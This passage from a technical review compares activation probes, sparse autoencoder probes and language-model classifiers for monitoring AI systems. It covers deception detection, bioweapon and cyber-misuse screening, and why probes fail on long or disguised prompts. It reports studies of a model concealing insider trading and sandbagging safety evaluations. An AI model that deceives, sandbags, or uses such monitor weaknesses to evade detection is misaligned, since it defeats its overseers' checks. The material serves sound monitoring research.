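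Chanin's audit also makes small improvements hard to trust. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each round. He left out the unlearning measure because it needs a chat model, so its reliability remains unknown.

### Tasks on which SAEs won

In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions in code. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method gave better suppression without doing more damage elsewhere. The task suits SAEs unusually well because regular expressions look very different from the surrounding code. A single latent therefore has a good chance of matching them, and an intervention tied to that latent can stay off for the rest of the program, whereas a prompt applies to everything the model writes. The result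 is good evidence for SAEs on narrow, recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence for their use on a concept such as harmful intent, which has no fixed form.

SAEs have also done well at unlearning in image generators. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of a diffusion model, which creates a picture by gradually removing noise. They found latents specific to an artistic style or a kind of object and used them to block it. Their method outperformed existing unlearning methods on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. This was a harder comparison than the one in *SAEBench*, because the competing methods were built for the same job. But the task is to stop a visible style or object from appearing, which is closer to suppressing regular expressions than to removing biological knowledge, which a model can express in many ways.

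### Deception

For deception, the simple method is again a linear probe. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents had relied on models with artificial backdoors. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which used more realistic situations. Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading in one test and deliberately did badly on safety evaluations in another. The researchers trained probes on simpler material, such as responses written under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested whether the probes generalised to these situations.

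The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

These figures set a high standard for SAE probes. The easiest test sets leave almost no room for improvement, as in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test, but the harder ones could show whether an SAE probe is better or worse.

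## Why sparse autoencoder probes lost to linear probes

Some early comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because the baselines were weak. SAE probes later lost to linear probes, even under the distribution shift that researchers had expected to favour them. Smith and colleagues list four possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of the concepts the model uses. The SAE may have learned those concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or its latents may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as they represent the real signal. The team guesses that several of these causes contributed. Better SAEs would fix only some of them.

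### Information lost in the reconstruction

An SAE splits each activation into a reconstruction and an error, h = D f(h) + b + error. A linear probe's weighted sum splits in the same way:

w·h = w·(D f(h) + b) + w·error

A probe on the reconstruction has only the first term, and it can make up for the missing one only to the extent that the latents predict the error. The toy SAE described earlier turned the activation (3.0, 1.0) into (2.9, 0.8). Suppose a second prompt has the activation (3.0, 0.6) and activates the same latent at the same strength, so its reconstruction is also (2.9, 0.8). A linear probe with weights (0, 5) and constant −4 scores the first prompt 1 and the second −1. It scores both reconstructions 0, and no other weights could separate them.

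The drop that Google DeepMind's team measured for probes on reconstructions, especially under distribution shift, is what this explanation predicts.

SAE probes lose some accuracy in the encoder's last step. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and then sets low values to zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that skipping the second step improved accuracy in classifying photographs for the SAEs with the strictest sparsity penalties. Without that step, the encoder's output is a linear function of the activation, so a linear classifier trained on it can do whatever an ordinary linear probe can, as long as the matrix preserves every direction. Skipping the step doesn't produce a better SAE, however, because the output is no longer sparse.

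An SAE can also lose a lot of information even when its total reconstruction error is tiny. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few extremely large values dominate the activations. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but loses 30% of everything else has a total error of only 0.3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers' SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

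Linear probes use the part of Qwen's activations outside the dominant direction. On four text classification tasks, they averaged 86.2% accuracy with the dominant direction included, 86.3% with it removed, and 38.7% when they used only that direction.

This problem probably didn't determine the results of the two main studies, though. Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. When Delisle and Tan checked published SAEs, they found that in those collections the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the total error suggested.

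### What an SAE probe can compute

An SAE probe can learn some functions that a linear probe can't, as the earlier example of two thresholded latents showed. An encoder can make information already in the activations easier to use, though it can't tell apart two prompts with identical activations.

In theory, sparse autoencoders could improve probes a lot. Through superposition, a model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. The concepts' directions then overlap, which can cause errors in a linear probe. Suppose weapons have the direction (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and chemistry (0.8, 0.6). A probe trained to separate weapons from cooking might have the weights (1, −1), so weapons score 1 and cooking scores −1. A new prompt about chemistry alone scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the probe classifies it as weapons. An ideal sparse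 decoder would represent the same activation with the chemistry direction alone, because that takes one active concept instead of two, and the weapons concept would be inactive.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give formulas for how many dimensions a model needs before someone can recover its concepts. If k concepts out of N are active at once, then, leaving out constants:

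- a nonlinear method needs about k × log(N/k) dimensions
- a linear method needs about (k² / log k) × log(N/k) dimensions

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. On these assumptions, a model can encode a concept linearly even though no linear probe can recover it reliably, and a good SAE should outperform one.

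SAE probes showed no such advantage on real tasks. Either trained SAEs are much worse than an ideal sparse decoder, or the tasks don't depend on a few concepts in the way the theory assumes.

### The role of labels

An SAE probe uses labels only to select latents and set their weights, because SAE training on unlabelled text has already fixed the latents' directions. A linear probe can use the labels to find any direction in the activations.

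This difference matters most for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000, and leaving it out adds 10 units of squared error each time. A latent for it would lower the average error by 0.0001. A latent that saves only 0.1 units on 1% of tokens would lower the average by 0.001, ten times as much, so an SAE with a limited number of latents will tend to represent the second pattern even if people want to detect the first. Fine-tuning on chat data, where the relevant concepts are presumably more common, closed about half the gap in the harmful-intent test, which is consistent with this explanation.

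Fitting a direction to the labels only partly explains the linear probe's advantage. If it were the main reason, the advantage should disappear when labels are scarce, but the 113-dataset study found no average benefit from SAE probes at any training size. A direction fitted closely to the training labels should also be more likely to fail when the data change, but in the harmful-intent test the linear probe was more robust than the SAE probe.

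### Concepts with no short formula

A sparse probe works only if a few latents are enough to predict the label. As an illustration, suppose that a harmfulness score is the sum of 40 independent parts with equal variance, and that the SAE has a perfect latent for each part. If each part has variance 1, the sum of k parts has standard deviation √k, the full score has standard deviation √40, and the covariance between them is k. The correlation is therefore

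k / (√k × √40) = √(k/40)

The best five latents correlate with the full score at about 0.35, and the best 20 at about 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes 36 or 37 latents. A linear probe could weigh all 40 parts, so it would outperform the SAE probe even though nothing is wrong with the SAE.

Probe accuracy on real models does keep rising as more latents become available. Delisle and Tan's results, averaged over their four tasks, include these:

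| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

All these probes averaged over the same tokens, so pooling doesn't explain the gap. We would expect this pattern if the concepts were spread over many latents, but also if the SAE had broken simple concepts into pieces, so the table can't show which is true.

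For harmful intent, the evidence is mixed. Five latents, far fewer than the 40-part illustration would require, were nearly enough on prompts like those in the training set. But the five-latent probes did worse on the shifted prompts, so the latents may have matched the training prompts better than they matched harmful intent itself.

Smith and colleagues point out that the linear probe's success would be surprising if harmful intent were simply a vague concept. A probe trained on one source should have failed on another if the labels followed no consistent pattern.

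### Missing, split and absorbed latents

Even if a concept is simple, the SAE may not have a usable latent for it. Three faults are common:

- A missing latent means that no learned direction matches the concept, so the probe has to approximate it with others.
- A split concept is spread over several latents, each active in only some contexts.
- An absorbed concept has gaps in its latent's coverage, like the animal latent that stays inactive on "dog".

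Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent from the activation.

Splitting and absorption can go unnoticed until the data change. Suppose a probe uses the animal latent, which doesn't fire on dogs. If 2% of the animals in the training prompts are dogs, the probe can find up to 98% of the animals. If half the animals in the new prompts are dogs, it can find at most 50%. A linear probe could still use the animal direction in the raw activations, which is present for dogs too.

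In the 113-dataset study, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AUROC of the "living room" latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when they translated the test prompts into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room" into 15 languages, and the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", left out the restriction to English.

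They also tested whether spurious latents were the cause instead. For each of three tasks on which SAE probes had generalised badly, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to rank latents lower if they seemed likely to fail on the altered prompts. For the "living room" task, o1 ranked the living-room latent first and a latent for scientific experiments last. The researchers then trained probes on the top k latents in this ranking, for k from one to eight.

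Spurious latents were probably not the main problem, because removing them on two tasks restored only a small part of the performance lost to the shift. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a task about question answering. On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the researchers conclude that the probe needed all eight latents. However, they also describe the AUROC as increasing by 0.077 after pruning, which contradicts that conclusion.

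The ranking relied on descriptions that could be wrong. In the same study, a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a ranking by description could easily have discarded it. There were also spurious latents, such as one that responded to strings of numbers but identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782. Wrong descriptions may have made pruning less effective, but better pruning wouldn't make an English-only latent respond to French.

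In the harmful-intent test there was less left to prune, because Smith and colleagues had already cleaned the data.

### Training for the wrong target

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations with low error and few active latents. This can hurt detection through absorption. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" adds (0, 1), and the activation for a dog is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly with two latents, one for each direction, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or with a single latent along (1, 1), at a penalty of λ. The second solution has a lower training loss but leaves the animal latent inactive on dogs.

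If the training target is the problem, SAEs that score better on it won't necessarily make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. All had about 16,000 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each architecture, they trained probes at several levels of sparsity and kept the best average AUROC. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

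The main comparison of the eight architectures found no significant improvement, but it could have missed small ones. It used 16 latents per probe, and in Chanin's audit, the 113-dataset test with that number of latents was one of the measures on which the winner changed with each round of training. The test did separate very different SAEs well, so a large improvement probably would have shown.

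Delisle and Tan's study offers a similar test of two other proxies, reconstruction and automated explanations. They removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Reconstruction outside that direction improved in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. For the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage, automated explanation scores rose clearly on five of eight models, fell on two and changed little on one. On Pythia 1.4B, the score (an AUROC) rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with one pair of language models writing and testing the explanations.

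With 20 latents, average probing accuracy over the four tasks changed by less than one percentage point on every model, ranging from a fall of 0.31 points on GPT-2 to a rise of 0.95 points on Pythia 1.4B.

This is good evidence that explanation scores can improve without the latents becoming more useful for probing. The method seems mainly to have replaced the latents at the top of the importance ranking, since descriptions of randomly chosen latents scored about the same before and after the change, within roughly 0.03. But the probes selected latents by how well they predicted the labels, so they may never have used the latents whose explanation scores rose so much.

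### Experiments with known features

Artificial activations let researchers compare an SAE with features they already know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations by adding up about 34 features at a time from a known set of 16,384. The features overlap, some tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies, such as animal and dog. Every feature is a linear direction, as SAE designers usually assume, so if SAEs fail on these activations, nonlinear features can't be the reason.

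Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each SAE latent as a classifier for the feature it matched best. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labels for each feature averaged 0.974. The researchers blame SAE architectures and training. That is plausible, but the linear probes also had the benefit of labels, and the SAEs were limited to one latent per feature. Training a probe on several latents would show how much of the gap comes from the latents themselves. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, which makes them more likely to mix features together. The researchers deliberately chose this size because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

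The benchmark also supports the explanation about training targets. One sparse autoencoder design, which picks its latents one at a time rather than all at once, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on classification. It used the overlap between features to reduce reconstruction error without learning the features themselves.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to find out which part of the SAE caused the failure. They created a distribution shift by combining concepts in new ways in the test data. For example, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data paired 1 with 3. They compared SAEs with a slower method that finds the best sparse combination of directions from scratch for each input. This method was nearly perfect at every size they tested when it used the true directions, but it still did worse when it used the directions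 an SAE had learned. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, many of which were far from the true ones, and replacing the encoder alone wouldn't help much.

The two studies seem to disagree about linear probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that a linear probe can be perfect on its training distribution and still fail on new combinations, while linear probes did almost perfectly in *SynthSAEBench*. With 34 of 16,384 features active, the formulas above give roughly 210 dimensions for a nonlinear method and 2,000 for a linear one, and *SynthSAEBench* has 768. The formulas leave out constants, so they can't show whether 768 dimensions are enough. *SynthSAEBench* also didn't test its linear probes on combinations deliberately kept out of their training data.

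Some evidence suggests that better directions would help on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned the directions with a classical method and decoded each input separately. This approach beat raw-activation probes on Pythia 70M, a very small model. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat one standard type of SAE on all eight datasets. But the classical method learned poor directions when there were many concepts, so the problem remains unsolved at the scale of current models.

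In both sets of artificial data, the main tests asked for a single known concept, so they say little about concepts with no short formula. An experiment that separates the explanations would need a model with known features, a label that combines several of them, and a shift between training and test data. Four comparisons on the shifted data would then locate the fault:

| Probe that does worse | Probe that does better | Likely cause |
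|---|---|---|
| A few true features | All the true features | The concept has no short formula |
| A few SAE latents | A few true features | Missing, split or absorbed latents, or a poor encoder |
| SAE latents from the usual encoder | The same directions, decoded separately for each input | A poor encoder |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | Linear probe on raw activations | Lost information |

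The board-game models that Kantamneni and colleagues suggest would make this test more realistic than artificial activations.

Smith and colleagues regard missing and badly learned concepts as problems that better training might solve. A concept too complex to express with a few latents is a more basic problem, because a sparse probe would miss part of it even if the SAE were perfect. Adding more latents would recover the missing part, but a probe that needs hundreds of latents is no longer easy to interpret, and interpretability was the main reason to prefer sparse SAE probes to linear probes.

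## 2025: probes compared with language-model classifiers

A linear probe can outperform sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes and still not be good enough to use. Companies often screen prompts with a second language model, trained or instructed to classify them. This takes much more compute than a probe, because the second model has to process every prompt from the start, while a probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. In 2025 several groups measured how much accuracy a company would lose by using a probe instead.

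### Anthropic's search for a cheaper classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples to recognise dangerous prompts and answers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to do the same job. They estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the classifier for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. They studied only prompt classifiers. Prompts make up most of the text a chatbot processes, and a prompt classifier reads the same text as the chatbot, so the two can share computation.

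The team trained its classifiers on about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models generated them all from a written description of permitted and restricted content. The team then varied the examples with jailbreak templates, other languages, ciphers and pre-written openings for the chatbot's answer.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, some in disguises that appeared in the training data and some in disguises held out of it. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers who had tried to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Each of those 2,500 prompts had produced a harmful answer, according to a classifier that read the model's output. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many innocent requests that look harmful, so the researchers expected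 more false positives than on ordinary traffic.

### Mean, moving-average and suffix probes

The researchers trained three linear probes on the main model's activations. The mean probe averages across tokens, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect on its output.

The moving-average probe has the same training but scores each token separately. It then keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens:

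sₜ = σ(w·hₜ)

EMAₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁, starting from EMA₀ = 0

EMA stands for exponential moving average. The prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches at any token. In this invented example, the third and fourth of five tokens are suspicious:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·h | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Score s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
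| Moving average | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The moving-average probe gives this prompt a score of 0.72. The mean of w·h is −0.6, so the mean probe gives it 0.35. If the user adds 100 harmless tokens at the end, each with w·h = −3, the mean probe's score falls to 0.05 and the moving-average score stays at 0.72. A single suspicious token affects the moving-average score less than it would affect a max-pooling score. If only the third token were suspicious, the moving average would peak at 0.49, while max pooling would give 0.95.

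For the suffix probe, the researchers add a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains information that enables biological harm. They include a warning that users may hide such content behind code words, such as "cake recipe" for anthrax. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the suffix, which should contain the information needed to answer the question. This probe requires more computation because the model has to process the extra text.

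### Retraining the last layer

The researchers also tried an option between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the chatbot's last layer to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". Using a copy leaves the chatbot's own answers unchanged, and because the classifier shares all the earlier layers with the chatbot, it adds about one layer of computation.

They also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers but found no clear improvement over retraining only one. In earlier experiments, linear probes had worked well until the final layer, which suggests that most of the information a classifier needs is available by then.

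### Log-space AUROC

A detector that flags a large share of harmless prompts is of little use for blocking requests, no matter how many harmful ones it catches. Ordinary AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the false positive rate, doesn't reflect this well, because 90% of the curve's width lies at false positive rates above 10%. Comparing detectors at a single low false positive rate would avoid this, but the researchers found that measure too noisy.

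They instead plotted false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as the range from 1% to 10%. The area under the resulting ROC curve is the log-space AUROC.

The scale can change which detector looks better. Suppose detector A catches 80% of harmful prompts throughout the range, while detector B catches 40% at false positive rates below 1% and 90% at higher rates. On the logarithmic scale, A averages 80% and B averages 65%. On an ordinary scale over the same range, B averages about 85%, because the part below 1% is a tenth as wide as the part above it.

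### Results on bioweapons prompts

For comparison, the researchers trained separate classifiers of several sizes on the same data. The four smallest used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model.

| Method | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
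| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The actual compute requirements depend on architectural details that Anthropic keeps confidential, so Cunningham and colleagues use illustrative values for some methods. Their general point doesn't depend on the exact figures, since a weighted sum or a single layer clearly takes much less compute than a large classifier.

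Of the two stronger probes, the moving-average probe performs better for the compute it uses. The suffix probe needs about as much compute as a small separate classifier and performs about as well as expected for that amount. The mean and moving-average probes use the same learned direction, so the difference between their results shows how much pooling matters.

The retrained layer performed as well on the test prompts as some separately trained classifiers, despite having a higher loss than they did on prompts like those in the training set. A team that chose classifiers by that loss could have rejected one of the best methods. The researchers think the larger model's representations helped the layer generalise.

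A major limitation of the comparison, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody attacked these probes directly. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without access to the new detectors, which used Claude 3 Sonnet models. The probes might do worse against someone trying to fool them, partly because they are built into the model under attack. The red-team prompts may also have favoured the probes, since the red-teamers had been trying to get past separate language-model classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested a later system against attackers for over 1,700 hours.

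The separate classifiers could also improve. The researchers note that small models might become the better choice if trained on much more data or to imitate larger ones.

### Cascades and their cost

A company doesn't have to choose between a probe and a large classifier. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores every prompt and passes on only those above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues used their strongest classifier, a fully trained version of the main model, as the second stage. They calculated the cost as

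total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. They ignored harmful prompts in this calculation because they assumed these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

If the first stage sends 5% of harmless prompts to the second, and the second stage uses as much compute as the main model, then the two stages together use 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's compute with the moving-average probe as the first stage. With the retrained layer, they use 4.25% + 5% = 9.25%.

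Both methods reduced the cost more than tenfold compared with running the full-sized classifier on every prompt, without a significant loss of performance. The saving would be smaller for a company that already used the 25% classifier, and it also depends on the illustrative costs.

The retrained layer generally performed better as a first stage, but the moving-average probe was the best choice when the total had to stay below 5%. At that limit, the retrained layer could pass on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the probe.

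Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage can remove harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, while missing few harmful ones. But an attacker could exploit this, because any harmful prompt that the first stage wrongly clears never reaches the second.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes with language models at detecting high-stakes conversations, a broader target than harmful intent. They define these as conversations in which the model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. This includes many requests with no harmful intent, such as a patient's request for medical advice.

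The researchers trained probes at layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 synthetic prompts written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, and the researchers discarded cases it rated as ambiguous.

The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.916 on the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well on the six datasets. Asking Llama 3.3 70B itself to classify the conversations worked better, although the paper reports its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers consider neither good enough for decisions that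 directly affect users.

The probe's main advantage is that it takes less computation. Its attention-pooled version needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison assumes that Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra computation.

Mean pooling was among the best methods here, although it had been the worst in Anthropic's study. Taking the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, a method similar to Anthropic's moving average, did worse. The results probably differ because the probes had different targets. The stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, while a request for help with a weapon can take up one sentence of a long prompt. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe could also miss a harmful request that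 made up only part of a prompt. One such prompt asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

Other mistakes came from individual words. The probe flagged a prompt about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Even so, it far outperformed a classifier that used only word statistics.

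In their summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so this doesn't show that probes make better use of them.

It is also unclear how much of any score reflects GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. The labels are therefore reasonable, but there is no sharp line between high and low stakes.

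Their cascade sends a language model the conversations the probe is least certain about, rather than all those above a threshold. It ranks conversations by probe score, selects those nearest the median, and averages the probe's and language model's scores for each one. With 1,000 conversations and a budget of 10%, it would send the middle 100. If the probe gave one of them 0.52 and the language model gave it 0.90, the final score would be 0.71.

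Combining the two methods often beat either one alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. The combination came close to Llama 3.3 70B while using less compute, but didn't beat it. The researchers don't recommend this exact design for real use, because it looks for difficult cases around the median probe score. That was reasonable in their tests, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. Google DeepMind later used a similar approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where a language model handles the 8% of cases with intermediate probe scores.

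### Asking the model before probing

Another simple baseline is to ask the main model whether a text is harmful. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI combined this with probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, asked the model to answer yes or no, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activations instead of relying on the answer. The method closely resembles Anthropic's suffix probe.

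They tested a version of GPT-4o on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probing after the question worked much better than ordinary last-token probing when training data was scarce, and it generalised well. Asking the model directly needed no training data and was a strong baseline, but all the probing methods could beat it with enough labelled examples. Their advantage was especially large for false answers, where the model was judging its own mistakes.

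This method saves less computation than an ordinary probe. OpenAI's version reformats the conversation as a passage, so the model has to process it again. A company checking several categories can process the passage once and add a short question for each.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes needed examples from the target datasets before they could beat a prompted model. They suggest that their results differ from Tillman and Mossing's because Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that was closer to their test data and put less effort into wording their prompts. Tillman and Mossing likewise say they probably underestimated direct questioning, because they did little work on the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering.

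Results from other groups also vary. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes detected harmful prompts better than GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. But Wang and colleagues found that models classified prompts accurately when asked directly, even where probes trained on the models' activations failed on unfamiliar data.

### When SAE probes beat raw activations

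Tillman and Mossing also found that, without the added question, probes on max-pooled SAE latents beat last-token probes on raw activations in most of their tasks. The main exception was sentiment classification with little training data, probably because most of the useful information was at the last token and pooling added noise.

The comparison was fairer than some earlier ones because the researchers tried max and mean pooling on raw activations, both of which did worse than using the last token. But they didn't try attention pooling, which was the stronger baseline in the 113-dataset study, so their results don't show that SAE probes would beat the best raw-activation probe.

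Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because max pooling worked equally well on the encoder's values before the step that sets most of them to zero. The benefit may come from pooling along the encoder's learned directions instead of along the coordinates of the residual stream.

The advantage also weakened under distribution shift. The researchers tested transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of four comparisons, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes that performed similarly on familiar data. Adding the question before using an SAE probe brought little further benefit. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes mainly for developers who have the resources to train an autoencoder but not to run extra computation on each prompt.

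Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a more favourable result on detecting personal information. Its SAE probes beat other methods when trained on synthetic data and tested on real production data. It also found that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common language-model judges of similar accuracy. This is a practical success under distribution shift, but personal information often has a recognisable form, as regular expressions do.

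The OpenAI and Goodfire results don't settle whether a developer should prefer an SAE probe to a classifier trained for the task. Tillman and Mossing didn't include a fine-tuned model in their experiments, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

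## 2026: probes built for production at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A detector in a live chatbot has to handle prompts far longer than its training examples and users trying to evade it. The 2025 comparisons covered little of either. In January 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, its main chatbot model. The study focused on unfamiliar inputs. The same month, Anthropic published a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers that uses a linear probe as the first stage, with a focus on cost and resistance to attack. Neither company's comparison includes a sparse autoencoder probe.

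### Cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini

Harmful and harmless requests about computer security look much alike. A student and an attacker may both ask how a particular break-in worked, and a programmer may want to find the same weakness that a criminal does. Google DeepMind's researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. They then measured errors on nine test sets, all of which differed in some way from the training data:

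- Two sets hold ordinary prompts, one short and one long. A detector should almost never flag these.
- Two sets hold hard negatives, which are harmless security questions in a single message or over several turns.
- Three sets hold undisguised attacks: short requests, requests inside very long prompts, and conversations that start innocently and become malicious.
- One set applies known jailbreaks to the short attacks.
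- One set disguises the short attacks as part of a story, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

Rewriting a harmful request to disguise it can accidentally make it harmless. The team therefore counted a disguised prompt as a successful attack only if Gemini's answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A language model compared the two answers.

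The researchers built the long prompts by adding whole public code repositories to a short request. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The team left long prompts out of the main training data. Training a probe requires the activations of every token, and the activations for many prompts of a million tokens each don't fit in the training chips' memory. When the team trained one probe on long prompts, it took 22 times the computing resources.

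### Why averages fail on long prompts

Harmless tokens dilute the mean of a probe's token scores, so a short harmful passage barely affects the mean in a very long prompt. If the passage has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1, the mean is (500 − 200) / 300 = 1 in a 300-token prompt, but (500 − 899,900) / 900,000, or almost exactly −1, in a 900,000-token prompt.

Attention pooling, which weights each token in proportion to exp(q·h), ought to help. Suppose q·h is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 403 times as much as a harmless one. In the short prompt, the harmful passage then has

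100 × 403 / (100 × 403 + 200) = 99.5%

of the total weight, and the prompt scores 4.97. In the long prompt its share is

100 × 403 / (100 × 403 + 899,900) = 4.3%

and the score falls to −0.74. The ratio between two tokens' weights stays the same, but the number of harmless tokens keeps growing until together they outweigh the passage. A larger gap in q·h would prevent this, and the harmful tokens would need a value of about 9.1 to hold half the weight. Short training prompts give the probe little reason to learn such a gap, since 6 already secures nearly all of the weight there.

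The results fit this explanation. On attacks inside long prompts, the linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% and the attention probe missed 87.88%. When the team trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.34%, so the design can handle long prompts with enough such training.

### Hard-max and rolling-window pooling

The researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One option was to replace the softmax average with a maximum. In their version, which they call MultiMax, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation h into a vector y. Several separate scoring directions, or heads, then each take their highest value anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these up:

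score = max over t of (v₁·yₜ) + max over t of (v₂·yₜ) + …

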